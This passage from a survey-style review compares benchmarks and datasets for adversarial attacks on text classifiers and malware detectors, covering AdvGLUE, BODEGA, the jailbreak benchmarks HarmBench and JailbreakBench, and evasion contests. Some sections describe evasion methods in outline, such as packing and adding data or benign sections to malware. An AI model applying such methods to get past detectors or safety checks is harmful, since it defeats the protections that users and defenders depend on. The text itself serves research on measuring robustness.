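Some of this is out of date. Both text surveys also described the lack of a standard toolbox as a problem, but TextAttack supplied one in 2020. A toolbox doesn't establish which texts or models to attack, though, and in malware research the shortage of common data has lasted longer. In 2025, Joyce and colleagues still gave that shortage as the reason researchers find it hard to compare their detectors with other people's.

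### Why text datasets give different results

Long documents help an attacker with unlimited queries but hinder one with few. IMDB film reviews average more than 200 words, and Rotten Tomatoes snippets about 20. An attack that may change 10% of the words can therefore change two in a snippet and 20 or more in a full review. However, an attack that ranks words by deleting each in turn needs roughly one query per word before it replaces anything. With a cap of 50 queries, it can rank all the words in a snippet and still try 30 or so replacements, but on a full review it runs out of queries during the ranking.

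The number of classes also affects how easily an attack can change a prediction. Most sentiment datasets have two labels, AG News has four topics and DBpedia has 14 categories. With two labels, an attack has to push the probability of the correct label below 0.5. A classifier that predicts star ratings might choose four stars with a probability of 0.35 over five stars with 0.33, and a very small change in those probabilities would reverse the choice. This mistake is also smaller, since a reader might have hesitated between the same two ratings.

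Attacks are slow, so researchers usually run them on a sample of the test set, and the choice of sample can change the result. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of long reviews and 50% of short ones. A sample with 80% long reviews gives a success rate of 82%, and one with 80% short reviews gives 58%. Two papers could therefore report very different success rates for the same dataset, attack and model.

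Even the name of the model is ambiguous. "BERT" refers to a design and a set of starting weights, which each research group then trains further on its own data. Two copies with equal accuracy can make different mistakes, so an adversarial example made for one may fail on the other. It is even harder to know which model a commercial service is running. Wang and colleagues took adversarial texts from nine papers and submitted them to ParallelDots, a commercial sentiment service. The service misclassified a few, including one that replaced "I" with "Excellent", but classified most correctly. They concluded that the examples transferred poorly between models, but gave no count. Repeating the trial would require the model that ParallelDots was running in 2019.

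### Why malware data are hard to share

Working malware is harder to share than film reviews because it is dangerous to store and could help criminals. Benign programs are also hard to share because most are copyrighted, and researchers who collect them have no right to distribute them. Joyce and colleagues say they are still "legally unable" to provide benign files, even though institutions from high schools to graduate schools use the original EMBER dataset.

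Existing collections avoid part of the problem. VirusShare offers more than 41 million malicious files but no benign ones, so researchers cannot measure a false positive rate with it alone. SOREL-20M, a dataset of 20 million Windows files from 2020, includes malicious programs that its makers disarmed before release. Disarming makes the programs safer to handle, but researchers cannot use them to test whether an attack preserves the original's behaviour.

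The most common solution is to release features without the files. Three recent datasets do this: EMBER2024, LAMDA (Haque, Hossain et al., 2025) and McNdroid (Kamol, Lopez et al., 2026). The teams behind LAMDA and McNdroid overlap.

| | EMBER2024 | LAMDA | McNdroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 3,238,315 files | 1,008,381 apps | 858,859 apps |
| Period | September 2023 to December 2024 | 2013 to 2025, without 2015 | 2013 to 2025, without 2015 |
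| File types | Windows, Android, Linux, PDF | Android | Android |
| Malware families | 6,787 | 1,380 | 1,354 |
| Features per file | 2,568 static | 4,561 static | 2,390 static, 17,483 behavioural, 2,793 from the call graph |
| Release | Hashes, features, labels, 14 trained classifiers, code | Hashes, features, labels, code | Features, labels, time-ordered splits, code |

EMBER2024, LAMDA and McNdroid all let researchers train detectors on older files and test them on newer ones. EMBER2024 covers the most file types, and its labels also describe what the malware does, such as encrypting files for ransom. LAMDA is the largest of the three for studying change over many years. McNdroid lets researchers compare static, behavioural and graph-based detectors on exactly the same apps. To make this possible, Kamol and colleagues started with about 1.5 million apps and dropped more than two-fifths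 of them because at least one of the three kinds of analysis had failed. Malware that resists analysis may therefore be underrepresented in McNdroid.

A feature-only release is enough for an attack in feature space, but an attack on real programs needs files to alter, run and check. The hashes help somewhat, since each one identifies an exact file. A researcher with a VirusTotal key can use Joyce and colleagues' code to download the EMBER2024 files, and approved academics can download the LAMDA apps from AndroZoo, the archive that supplied them. Access depends on permission and sometimes on money, and two groups that each download part of the list may get different files.

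Anyone who alters a real file also has to convert it into features exactly as the dataset's makers did. This has become cumbersome with the older EMBER datasets, whose code depends on outdated versions of a software library. EMBER's second feature set had 2,381 numbers and the current one has 2,568, so "a detector trained on EMBER" could refer to several different targets.

### Which files count as malware

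Nobody can examine millions of files by hand, so the makers of these datasets rely on VirusTotal and count how many antivirus products flag each file. The number required to label a file malware varies. Haque and colleagues and Kamol and colleagues require four, while Joyce and colleagues require five that have no known business relationship, because products that share an engine do not give independent results. Of the two Android datasets in Scano and colleagues' tests, APG required more than four and ELSA more than ten. A file that seven unrelated products flag therefore counts as malware in all of these datasets except ELSA.

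A high threshold gives more reliable labels, but it selects malware that many products already recognise, which is probably easier for a new detector to recognise too. All three newer datasets also leave out doubtful cases. LAMDA and McNdroid, for example, exclude apps with one, two or three flags. Both give each app's flag count, so a researcher can test a threshold stricter than four, but not a looser one. False positive rates measured on such data may be lower than in real use, where a detector also has to judge the doubtful files.

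### The ratio of benign to malicious files

Most programs a detector scans in daily use are harmless, but many datasets contain nearly equal numbers of benign and malicious samples. EMBER2024 has an equal split in both its training and test sets. Haque and colleagues also aimed for an equal split so that detectors would encounter more malware families, but malicious apps were scarce in some years, and their dataset is 37% malware overall. TESSERACT, an older Android dataset, has nine benign apps for each malicious one.

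The ratio changes some metrics and leaves others alone. If a detector catches a share TPR of malware, and there are $r$ benign files for each malicious one, the share of its alarms that are real (its precision) is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}}{\text{TPR} + r \cdot \text{FPR}}.$$

Joyce and colleagues trained a detector with LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, and it caught 94.48% of malware at an FPR of 1%. The same detector would give these results at different ratios:

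| Benign files per malicious file | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.97 |
| 9 | 91% | 0.93 |
| 99 | 49% | 0.64 |

Attack success rates count only malicious files, so the ratio of benign to malicious files in the test set does not affect them, but the ratio in the training set can. Unless its operator resets the threshold, a detector trained mostly on benign files tends to need more evidence before it flags a file, so an attacker has to hide less to evade it.

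The ratio also complicates one of EMBER2024's main results, on its "challenge set" of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first. Joyce and colleagues measured PR AUC, which averages precision over the possible catch rates. Their detector scored 0.9971 on the ordinary test set and 0.5722 on the challenge set. But the ordinary test had one benign file per malicious file and the challenge test had about 48, so the score would have fallen somewhat even with ordinary malware. ROC AUC, the chance that a random malicious file gets a higher score than a random benign one, is a fairer guide because the ratio does not affect it. It fell from 0.9969 to 0.9542, so the share of pairs in which the benign file scored higher rose from 0.3% to 4.6%. The challenge files are harder to detect, but the drop in PR AUC exaggerates the difference.

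### Duplicates, families and packed files

A detector can recognise a test file from memory if its training set contains a near-copy. Kamol and colleagues removed only exact copies, so two apps that differ in a single byte could both remain. Joyce and colleagues also removed near-copies, using a fingerprint that stays similar when files are similar. However, they compared each file only with others from the same week, so a test file may still closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. It is unclear whether near-copies raise or lower an attack's success rate. The detector might recognise an altered file from its near-copy in the training set, or it might have memorised details that an attacker can easily change.

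Malware families raise a similar problem on a larger scale. Twelve of the 6,787 families in EMBER2024 supply 34% of the malware in its training and test sets. An attack that worked on every file from those twelve families and on nothing else would succeed on about a third of a random sample of that malware. Researchers should therefore break success rates down by family, or at least limit how many files each family contributes.

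The EMBER2024 test set also has 2,709 files from 75 families that do not occur in the training set. The detector's PR AUC on these was 0.8992, with about 112 benign files per malicious one. This was far better than its result on the challenge set, despite the less favourable ratio. New families were much easier for it to detect than the files the antivirus products had missed.

Datasets also differ in how many of their files are packed, and this difference can be missed when comparing success rates. A packed program stores its code in compressed or encrypted form and unpacks it when it runs, so static features mostly describe the packaging. If the malware in a dataset is often packed and the benign software seldom is, a detector can do well by learning to flag packed files. An attack that makes a file look less packed would then succeed without disguising anything malicious. In EMBER2024,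 99,235 files, about 6% of the malware, have a label naming the packer. The true share is probably higher, because the labels depend on what antivirus products mentioned. Benign files have no such labels, since no product flagged them, so a researcher would need another tool to count the packed ones.

### Training on the past, testing on the future

A random split puts files from the same months into the training and test sets, so the detector learns from some files that are newer than those it is tested on, which no deployed detector could do. To prevent this, Joyce and colleagues trained on the first 52 weeks of their data and tested on the last 12. They take the high scores on those 12 weeks as a sign that their features hold up well over short periods. That is plausible, but they report no test on files from the training period, which would have shown how much accuracy the detector lost.

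Over years, the loss is severe. Researchers call the cause concept drift: both malicious and benign software change until the patterns that a detector learned no longer fit. Haque and colleagues trained detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later ones. These are the averages for LightGBM:

| Test apps | F1 score | Malware missed | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
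| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

The F1 scores fell most sharply from 2016 to 2017 and from 2023 to 2024. Those drops may not be entirely due to drift, because malware was scarce in the 2017 and 2024 data and scarcity alone lowers F1. The share of malware missed doesn't depend on how common malware is in the data, and its rise from under 2% to 64% leaves little doubt that the detector became much worse over time. The decline was uneven, with higher F1 scores in 2019 to 2022 than in 2018.

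Kamol and colleagues found much the same after training on 2013 alone. With static features, LightGBM's F1 score was 91.6% on apps from 2014 and 35.7% on those from 2018 to 2025. Combining kinds of features raised the later score to 47.9%, but they report the best of several combinations for each period, which makes the combined approach look better than it is. Regular retraining helped more. A method by Chen and colleagues, which selects up to 400 apps a month for labelling and retrains, reached 70.5% on the later apps with static features.

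Attack success rates against an old detector are hard to interpret. Take 1,000 malicious apps and an attack that hides half of the apps a detector catches. By the LAMDA averages, a fresh detector catches about 980 of the apps before the attack and misses about 510 after it. An aged detector catches only about 360 before the attack and misses about 820 after it. The attack success rate is 50% in both cases because it counts only the apps caught before the attack. The apps that an aged detector still catches are also probably those that most resemble the old malware, so a success rate on them may not carry over to the rest. Such differences could explain why AdvDroidZero succeeds less often on the newer apps in ELSA, whose competition also has a track for drift, than on those in APG.

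Information from the future can also leak in through the features. Kamol and colleagues used only their training apps from 2013 to choose the features a detector should look for, such as permissions and addresses. Haque and colleagues seem to have built a single feature list from the training portion of every year. If so, a detector trained on their 2013 and 2014 apps would use a list that reflects what became common later, even though it had never seen the later apps.

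### Commercial scanners as targets

An attack on a real antivirus product is the least repeatable kind of test, though it looks the most convincing. Vendors continually update their signatures and models, and outside researchers cannot keep a copy of last month's version.

An evasion rate against commercial scanners needs a date, because their verdicts on the same file can change. All of VirusTotal's products missed the files in EMBER2024's challenge set on the first scan, but at least 30 days later, five or more unrelated products flagged each one. An attack that left these files unchanged would have had a 100% evasion rate on the first scan. Joyce and colleagues chose the files because the verdicts had changed, so the set doesn't show how often this happens.

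Testing can also change the target. VirusTotal shares submitted files with antivirus companies, which may use them to improve their products, so a second team that tries the same attack may face scanners already updated to detect it. A team that tests its own attack in several rounds has the same problem.

Submitting the originals and the altered files on the same day removes only some of the uncertainty. The scanners may have had the original on record for years, whereas any altered version is new to them, and some signatures match only the exact file. Part of the drop in detection then comes from novelty alone. Scano and colleagues' test with re-signed apps is a good control for this.

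## Shared benchmarks for attacks on text

Several groups have tried to standardize the data, target models and rules of text attacks so that researchers can compare results. They all call their work a benchmark, but they use the word for three different things. A toolkit is software that runs many attacks through one interface. A stored set is a fixed list of adversarial examples made in advance. A live protocol is a set of rules for generating new adversarial examples against each new model.

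| | What goes in | What comes out | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolkit | An attack, a model and some texts, all chosen by the user | Altered texts, a success rate and a query count | How the result compares with that of a user who chose other settings |
| Stored set | A classifier, or a detector of altered text | Its accuracy on the stored examples | How it would do against an attack aimed at it |
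| Live protocol | A model or defence | Its accuracy under fresh attacks | How it would do against attacks outside the protocol |

### Toolkits

Besides its 16 attacks, TextAttack provides 82 trained models, according to *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024*, and users can run any of the attacks with a single command. Morris and colleagues also compared their versions' results with those in the original papers. The main alternative is OpenAttack, which Zeng and colleagues released in 2021 with 15 attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) presents it as an improvement on TextAttack because it includes attacks on whole sentences, supports Chinese as well as English, and can run several processes at once. Both toolkits serve languages with plenty of data. *Human-in-the-Loop Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024) describes a separate system in which people help build a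 benchmark in Tibetan.

A toolkit makes an experiment easier to repeat, but two toolkits can implement the same attack differently. The best evidence comes from Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *TCAB*, who used both toolkits to make a large collection of adversarial examples. They ran both versions of TextBugger, an attack based largely on typos, against the same three kinds of classifier with a cap of 500 queries per text. These are the success rates:

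| Dataset | TextAttack's TextBugger | OpenAttack's TextBugger |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets on climate change | 74% | 81% |
| IMDB film reviews | 57% | 79% |
| SST-2 film reviews | 68% | 65% |
| Wikipedia comments | 65% | 74% |
| Hatebase comments | 56% | 54% |
| Civil Comments | 95% | 97% |

The 22-point gap on IMDB may be partly due to the choice of reviews, since the numbers of successes imply about 42,000 attempts with OpenAttack and 14,000 with TextAttack. On the Wikipedia comments, however, each toolkit's version made about 7,400 attempts, and the success rates still differed by nine points. A paper that reports a result for TextBugger therefore has to name the toolkit.

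Faults in a toolkit also carry over to everything built with it. The IGA attack never succeeded on IMDB in Asthana and colleagues' tests, and it also failed there in *Toward Stronger Textual Attack Detectors* (Colombo, Picot and colleagues, 2023). Both teams used TextAttack's version, which may handle long reviews badly, so their results are not independent evidence that IMDB classifiers resist IGA. Colombo and colleagues tried some other attacks but left them out because they were too weak or crashed.

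The toolkits are also getting old. In January 2025, Wang and Lin found no attacks from after 2020 in either TextAttack or OpenAttack. A researcher who relies on them for a "standard" set of attacks will miss most of the attacks that use large language models to rewrite text.

### Stored sets of adversarial examples

Attacks can take hundreds of queries per text, so reusing existing adversarial examples saves a lot of computation. Reuse also allows testing of a commercial service, since the tester needs only the service's answers. Researchers have built separate sets of examples for identifying attacks, detecting altered text, and measuring how robust a classifier is.

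TCAB (Text Classification Attack Benchmark) contains 1,504,607 successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers. Three of its six datasets are for sentiment analysis and three are for detecting abusive comments. Asthana and colleagues attacked only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. In the abuse datasets, they attacked only toxic comments, because few attackers want a harmless comment flagged. They count twelve attack methods, with the two versions of TextBugger counted separately.

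TCAB is for training and testing models that identify which attack, if any, produced a given text. Such models could help a website link abusive posts to the same attacker. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best baseline distinguished altered texts from unaltered ones with 90.5% to 97.3% accuracy, depending on the dataset. It correctly identified the attack, or the absence of one, 56.7% to 80.4% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing.

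The set is less suitable for measuring robustness, because many of its examples are invalid. Asthana and colleagues had five people rate each of 5,581 altered texts, and found that 67.6% kept their original label. In one that didn't, IGA had changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", which the classifier correctly labelled positive. Only about half of the altered sentiment texts kept their label, compared with 81% of the abusive comments. The six datasets had similar shares of the rated sample, but sentiment texts make up about three-quarters of the whole collection. Weighting each dataset's rate by its number of attacks gives an estimate of 57% for the whole collection. If that is right, more than 600,000 of the "successful" attacks changed the correct label.

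STAKEOUT, a benchmark by Colombo and colleagues, tests detectors that flag altered text so that a system can reject it. It contains the results of nine attacks on BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on SST-2, IMDB and the news-topic dataset AG News. The attacks include TFAdjusted, the strict version of TextFooler. Attack success rates depended much more on the dataset than on whether the classifier was BERT or RoBERTa. The attacks targeted only the classifier, so a detector's score on STAKEOUT doesn't show how well it would catch an attacker who was also trying to evade the detector.

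*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) is a stored set for testing a different kind of classifier, one that decides whether a person or a machine wrote a text. It has over 6 million machine-written texts from 11 language models in 8 domains, with 11 attacks and 4 ways of choosing the next word. Attacks easily fooled the 12 detectors tested, 4 of them closed-source, although makers of such detectors often claim an accuracy of 99% or more. Unfamiliar language models and changes in how a model chose its words also fooled them easily, even without an attack. A detector can therefore score low overall on RAID for reasons unrelated to its resistance to attack, so the results for each condition are more useful. The 11 language models are also several generations old.

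### How AdvGLUE filtered its examples

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, took more care over validity. Their benchmark, AdvGLUE, is an adversarial version of five tasks from GLUE, a standard test of language understanding. Besides sentiment, the tasks include deciding whether two questions mean the same thing and whether one sentence follows from another. They applied 14 attack methods and filtered most of the resulting examples in four steps:

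1. An example made to fool one of three surrogate models had to fool the other two as well.
2. The attack could change at most 15% of the words. (For attacks on whole sentences, they kept the examples most similar to the originals.)
3. At least four of five human annotators had to agree on a label.
4. That label had to be the original one.

The abstract of *Adversarial GLUE* states that around 90% of the generated examples changed the original meaning or misled human annotators. The detailed results, which cover five attacks that change individual words, don't support this:

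| Task | Did not fool all three models | Too many words changed | Annotators disagreed | Annotators chose another label | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 61.5% | 16.0% | 8.1% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| MNLI | 41.4% | 39.4% | 8.6% | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| RTE | 56.0% | 21.4% | 7.1% | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| QNLI | 63.6% | 18.6% | 9.2% | 3.3% | 5.4% |
| QQP | 50.7% | 34.0% | 5.7% | 4.7% | 5.0% |

Automatic filters removed most of the examples before any annotator saw them, usually because the examples did not fool all three models. An example that fools only one model can still be valid. The annotators rejected 10% to 14% of all the examples, or 53% to 71% of those they saw. The second range better measures how often these attacks produce invalid text, though it covers only examples that passed the automatic filters.

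Wang and colleagues tested ten models, four of them trained with methods meant to improve robustness. The best, DeBERTa, averaged 60.9 on AdvGLUE and 92.7 on ordinary GLUE. BERT's average fell from 85.8 on GLUE to 33.7 on AdvGLUE. Wang and colleagues kept the test set hidden and asked participants to upload their models to a server, to stop developers from training on the answers.

AdvGLUE's filter rates and scores measure different things. Every example that passed the filters had already fooled three models, so a score of 33.7 doesn't mean that an attack on BERT succeeds two-thirds of the time. About a third of the test set skipped the filters because it came from human writers, templates or added distractions such as random web addresses. Models did worst on some of these examples. BERT got 24% right on the ones with distractions, compared with 42% on those made with TextFooler.

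### Why stored examples understate a new model's weakness

An attack looks for the particular changes that fool its target. Another model may have just as many weaknesses in different places.

Suppose an attack on model A finds adversarial examples for 80 of 100 reviews, and someone stores those examples as a test set. Model B misclassifies only 30 of the 80, so its accuracy on the stored set is 62.5%. But a fresh attack on B might also succeed on 80 of the 100 reviews by choosing different words, leaving B with 20% accuracy. In that case, the two models would be equally vulnerable to attacks aimed at them, but comparing them on the stored set, where A scores 0%, would make B look far more robust.

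Even retraining the same model can have this effect. Wang and colleagues retrained their surrogate BERT with different random seeds before testing it on AdvGLUE. The original surrogate would have scored 0% on the TextFooler examples, since the first filter kept only those that fooled it. The retrained BERT got 42% of them right, and DeBERTa got 65%.

Models score much lower against fresh attacks than on stored examples. When Wang and Lin ran TextFooler directly against DeBERTa, the model's accuracy was 8.6% on SST-2 and 9.9% on another set of film reviews. Attacking the model directly does not explain the whole difference, because they also used a smaller DeBERTa and different tasks, and did not have people remove invalid examples. Even so, the gap is too large to treat a score on a stored set as an estimate of accuracy under attack.

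Requiring an example to fool three models reduces the problem, because the examples that remain exploit weaknesses the models share. ELECTRA, which was not a surrogate, averaged 41.7 on AdvGLUE, below RoBERTa's 50.2, so the filter didn't only lower the surrogates' scores. But all the surrogates were versions of BERT and RoBERTa, so a model that processes text very differently might do well on AdvGLUE and still be easy to attack directly.

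### Live protocols

Wang and Lin designed their benchmark, *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, to compare defences. They considered an earlier benchmark by Li and colleagues too narrow because it had only two datasets and no defences from after 2020. Their own has six datasets, covering sentiment, paraphrase, inference and common-sense questions. They tested seven existing defences and a new one of their own on BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and the more recent BGE-M3. For each combination they tested, they trained the model with the defence, then attacked it with TextFooler and TextBugger at TextAttack's default settings. On the common-sense questions, they used only TextFooler.

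They also attacked every text in each test set, whereas most earlier studies used a small sample. Using the whole test set removes any doubt about how researchers chose the sample and reduces sampling error. For an accuracy near 50%, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points with 200 texts and 2.3 points with the 1,821 in the SST-2 test set.

The table shows RoBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler with some of the defences. MR is another set of film reviews, MRPC tests paraphrase detection, and SciTail tests inference. The last column gives the training time on SST-2 relative to training without a defence.

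| Defence | SST-2 | MR | MRPC | SciTail | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8% | 6.8% | 6.1% | 42.8% | 1 |
| PGD | 8.8% | 6.3% | 5.3% | 43.3% | 6.3 |
| Adversarial label smoothing | 23.5% | 17.1% | 10.6% | 44.2% | 1.2 |
| TTSO | 45.6% | 42.4% | 46.4% | 51.3% | 1.1 |
| TTSO++ | 48.9% | 43.4% | 50.4% | 53.2% | 1.1 |

PGD is a form of adversarial training that changes the numerical vectors of words instead of the words themselves. It took six times as long and hardly helped, probably because a small change to a vector seldom corresponds to a real change of word. Label smoothing trains the model to be less certain of its answers. TTSO divides the model's scores by a "temperature" of 10 during training, before it converts them to probabilities. Wang and Lin's own method, TTSO++, varies the temperature with the entropy $H(p)$ of the model's probabilities, which measures how uncertain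 the model is:

$$T = T_{\text{base}} + \alpha H(p).$$

The large gain over PGD is well beyond sampling error, but it may not all be real robustness. TextFooler and TextBugger use the model's probabilities to decide which words to change, and TTSO and TTSO++ alter how those probabilities behave. Wang and Lin cite a warning by Raina and colleagues that badly calibrated models can create an "illusion of robustness", because their probabilities hardly change when the input changes slightly, which leaves nothing to guide the attack. Raina and colleagues proposed TTSO as a way to get true robustness. Attacks at default settings can't show whether it does this, because they don't adapt to the defence. Gradient attacks on images had the same limitation when defences spoiled the gradient. An attack designed to cope with TTSO would be a better test.

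Wang and Lin left out large language models because in early trials Llama 3 and Phi-3 were less accurate than BERT on unaltered texts. They argue that resistance to attack means little in a model that is often wrong anyway. That is a reasonable argument for excluding the models they tried, but not language models in general. In *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023) trained two sizes of Google's Gemma on four tasks, and on each task the better of the two was more accurate than BERT.

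### Scoring similarity instead of setting a threshold

BODEGA, a benchmark by Przybyła and colleagues, simulates an attacker who wants to get past a website's misinformation filter. It covers four tasks: recognising highly partisan news articles, propaganda in single sentences, false claims, and rumours in Twitter threads. The attacker sees the classifier's score, knows its general design and has the training data. BODEGA records the number of queries but doesn't cap it, since real websites' limits vary widely. It has an untargeted version and a targeted one, which starts only from misinformation that the classifier catches.

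Its main innovation is the way it scores attacks. Most tests set a minimum similarity and count the successes above it, but nobody knows what minimum would guarantee that a news article keeps its credibility label. BODEGA makes similarity part of the score instead. For an original text $x$ and an altered text $x'$,

$$\text{BODEGA}(x, x') = \text{Con} \times \text{Sem} \times \text{Char}.$$

Con is 1 if the classifier's label changed and 0 if it didn't. Sem is a measure of similar meaning from a trained model called BLEURT. Char is

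$$1 - \frac{d(x, x')}{\max(|x|, |x'|)},$$

where $d$ is the smallest number of characters that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The final score is the average over all the texts, including those on which the attack failed.

Scoring similarity as well as success can change the ranking of attacks. SCPN, which rewrites whole sentences, changed the label of 82% of the partisan news articles, compared with 77% for TextFooler. But SCPN's average similarity scores were 0.09 for meaning and 0.02 for characters, so its BODEGA score was 0.00, while TextFooler's was 0.34. BERT-ATTACK, which takes its replacement words from a language model, had the highest score on that task, 0.56.

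The character term is harder to justify. It rewards misspellings that a reader might not notice, but it also penalises good paraphrases. A faithful rewrite with a meaning score of 0.9 and a character score of 0.4 gets 0.36. An attack that swaps one crucial word, with a meaning score of 0.7 and a character score of 0.97, could get 0.68 even if it reversed the claim. This problem will matter more as more attacks use language models to rewrite text.

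Przybyła and colleagues read the 20 highest-scoring examples of one attack on each task. Overall, 82.5% kept enough of their meaning to count as successes, but 8 of the 20 in rumour detection did not, so the score is a poor guide for Twitter threads. The 2024 misinformation contest also used BODEGA scores, and its human readers rejected most of the texts from the top-scoring entry.

Przybyła and colleagues ran 256 experiments, testing eight attacks against four classifiers on both versions of four tasks. They found that larger models were not reliably safer. In the targeted version of the fact-checking task, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against the larger Gemma, which has 7 billion parameters. The paper's claim that attacks on Gemma were up to 27% more successful comes from this result. On partisan news, BERT was more vulnerable, with a score of 0.57 compared with 0.31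 for the larger Gemma. Small differences between models are not reliable, because BODEGA saves time by attacking only about 400 texts per task, and the targeted version uses about half of those or fewer.

Przybyła and colleagues tested TREPAT, their attack based on language models, on BODEGA's four tasks, against the same classifiers. They allowed only 50 queries per text, so their scores are not comparable with BODEGA's original scores, which had no query limit. To compare TREPAT with older attacks, they had to rerun the older attacks with the same 50-query limit.

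### From labels to answers

Conversational language models need a different kind of benchmark because they output text instead of a label. The two best-known benchmarks for jailbreaks appeared in 2024. HarmBench, by Mazeika and colleagues, fixes 510 harmful requests, the trained model that judges the answers, and the length of the answers, since a longer answer has more chances to contain something harmful. JailbreakBench, by Chao and colleagues, has 100 harmful requests, a fixed judge, and named versions of its target models. It also stores the prompts that attacks produced, so it combines a live protocol with a stored set.

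Both benchmarks use a judge instead of comparing labels. The difficult decision is therefore about the output rather than the input, which can be gibberish. A shared judge removes one source of disagreement between papers, though its error rates can still differ between attacks and models.

Other problems carry over from classifiers. A stored prompt that broke one model may fail on another that is just as vulnerable to a new attack. Developers can train a model to refuse the published requests, but this may do little to change how it responds to similar unpublished ones. Fixing the versions of the target models makes results repeatable, but the results soon become dated. JailbreakBench began with Vicuna, Llama 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and an attack's success rate on those models is weak evidence of how well it would work on current ones.

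## Shared benchmarks for attacks on malware detectors

Building a malware benchmark involves the same choices as building one for text, but malware is also dangerous to share and may stop working after an attack alters it. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025), in *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems*, still found a lack of comprehensive frameworks for testing defences in fields such as Android malware detection, where features are ones and zeros. But researchers have made several partial attempts since 2019, including toolkits, stored sets and live protocols.

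### Twelve attacks on two datasets

In one early attempt, Podschwadt and Takabi (2019), in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification*, ran twelve attacks on networks of the same design. They trained one network on Drebin's Android apps, using only 500 of about 550,000 features, and another on APDS, a set of 398 apps described only by their permissions. All the attacks were white-box and altered feature vectors, not apps. These are some of the evasion rates:

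| Attack | Drebin | APDS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.6% | 11.7% |
| JSMA (adds the most helpful feature, then repeats) | 32.8% | 100% |
| dFGSM (follows the gradient, then rounds to 0 or 1) | 15.0% | 100% |
| BCA (changes one feature per step) | 12.7% | 13.7% |
| MalGAN (trains a network to write altered vectors) | 0% | 77.1% |

The success rates and the ranking of the attacks depended on the dataset. BCA had a higher success rate than MalGAN on Drebin but a far lower one on APDS. These rates include apps that the network missed without any attack, and BCA barely raised the rate above that baseline on APDS. MalGAN's 0% success rate on Drebin means that its changes led the network to catch malware it had previously missed.

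The APDS results come from only about 50 malicious test apps. The comparison lists twelve attacks, but Podschwadt and Takabi note that two of them, JSMA and inc_neg, use the same strategy. These two have identical rates on both datasets.

Nobody altered an actual app, so the results don't show whether any of these attacks would produce working malware. A challenge from the research group ALFA-group had the same limitation, because its track for attacks on Windows detectors gave contestants feature vectors instead of programs.

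### The evasion competition

Contestants in the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition had to alter real malware. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame proposed the competition. Endgame could supply the detectors, and MRG Effitas, which tests antivirus products, could host the malware and build a platform for entries.

Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition* describes a 2019 contest in which contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and the code and parameters of three open-source detectors. Each altered program earned one point for each detector it evaded, so a perfect score was 150. According to SECRET (2020), a Brazilian research group that came second, the organisers also ran every altered program in a sandbox and required it to produce the same indicators of compromise as the original.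 These indicators are traces of an infection, such as new files or connections to certain servers. This is a much better check than seeing whether the program starts, though it has the usual limits of a sandbox test.

Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) reports that several contestants completely evaded all three detectors and dozens more got high scores. In Hacktivity's talk *Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2020), an organiser said it had not been very hard to find a generic solution that worked against all three. Contestants had used packing, extra sections and data added to the end of the file. These results are good evidence that the three detectors were weak, but they are less useful for comparing attacks, because the best entries all reached the maximum score and only speed separated them. SECRET's team,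 for example, evaded every detector but came second because another team had done so earlier.

CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* reports that the organisers added a track for defenders in 2020. A detector qualified only if it flagged less than 1% of benign files, missed less than 10% of malware, and returned an answer within five seconds. Three detectors qualified, including one from the organisers. Attackers saw only the detectors' outputs, and the organisers broke ties by the number of queries.

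However, contestants did not all have the same access. SECRET's team had entered one of the three detectors, so it knew the internals of a target that was a black box to others. It also had its own sandbox and copies of the 2019 detectors, so it could test ideas without submitting them. The official query count would not include these tests.

*Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes PEberus, which won the defenders' track. PEberus combined several kinds of classifier with a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. Its win shows that diverse defences can withstand attackers who did not help design them, but it had only two rivals. The stateful defence also makes the result harder to reproduce, because the verdict on a file may depend on other contestants' earlier submissions.

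The 2021 edition added phishing to make it easier for people without malware experience to take part, according to Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021). The contest over ten phishing pages described earlier was part of this edition. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* confirms that malware detectors were still among the targets. Adversa AI joined as an organiser in 2022, when the two tracks were phishing and face recognition (Adversa AI, 2022). The malware contest therefore seems to have run for only three years.

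### A toolkit for Windows attacks

pralab's *secml_malware*, usually called secml-malware, is a Python library for attacking machine-learning detectors of Windows malware. Demetrio and Biggio introduced it in 2021, and its developers were still updating the code in September 2025. It contains both white-box and black-box attacks, so researchers can run the same implementation of an attack instead of each writing their own.

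One of these attacks, GAMMA, uses a genetic algorithm to choose benign content and adds it to a malicious file, either in new sections or at the end. In its developers' test on 200 files, adding sections reduced the average number of antivirus products on VirusTotal that flagged a file from 46.6 to 34.5.

The library standardises how an attack works, but not the test conditions. When Košťál and Jureček used GAMMA for the dataset described below, they had to write a script to run it. They chose the malware and the source of the benign content themselves, and used MalConv as the target. Another team could use the same code with different choices and get a very different success rate, as with the text toolkits.

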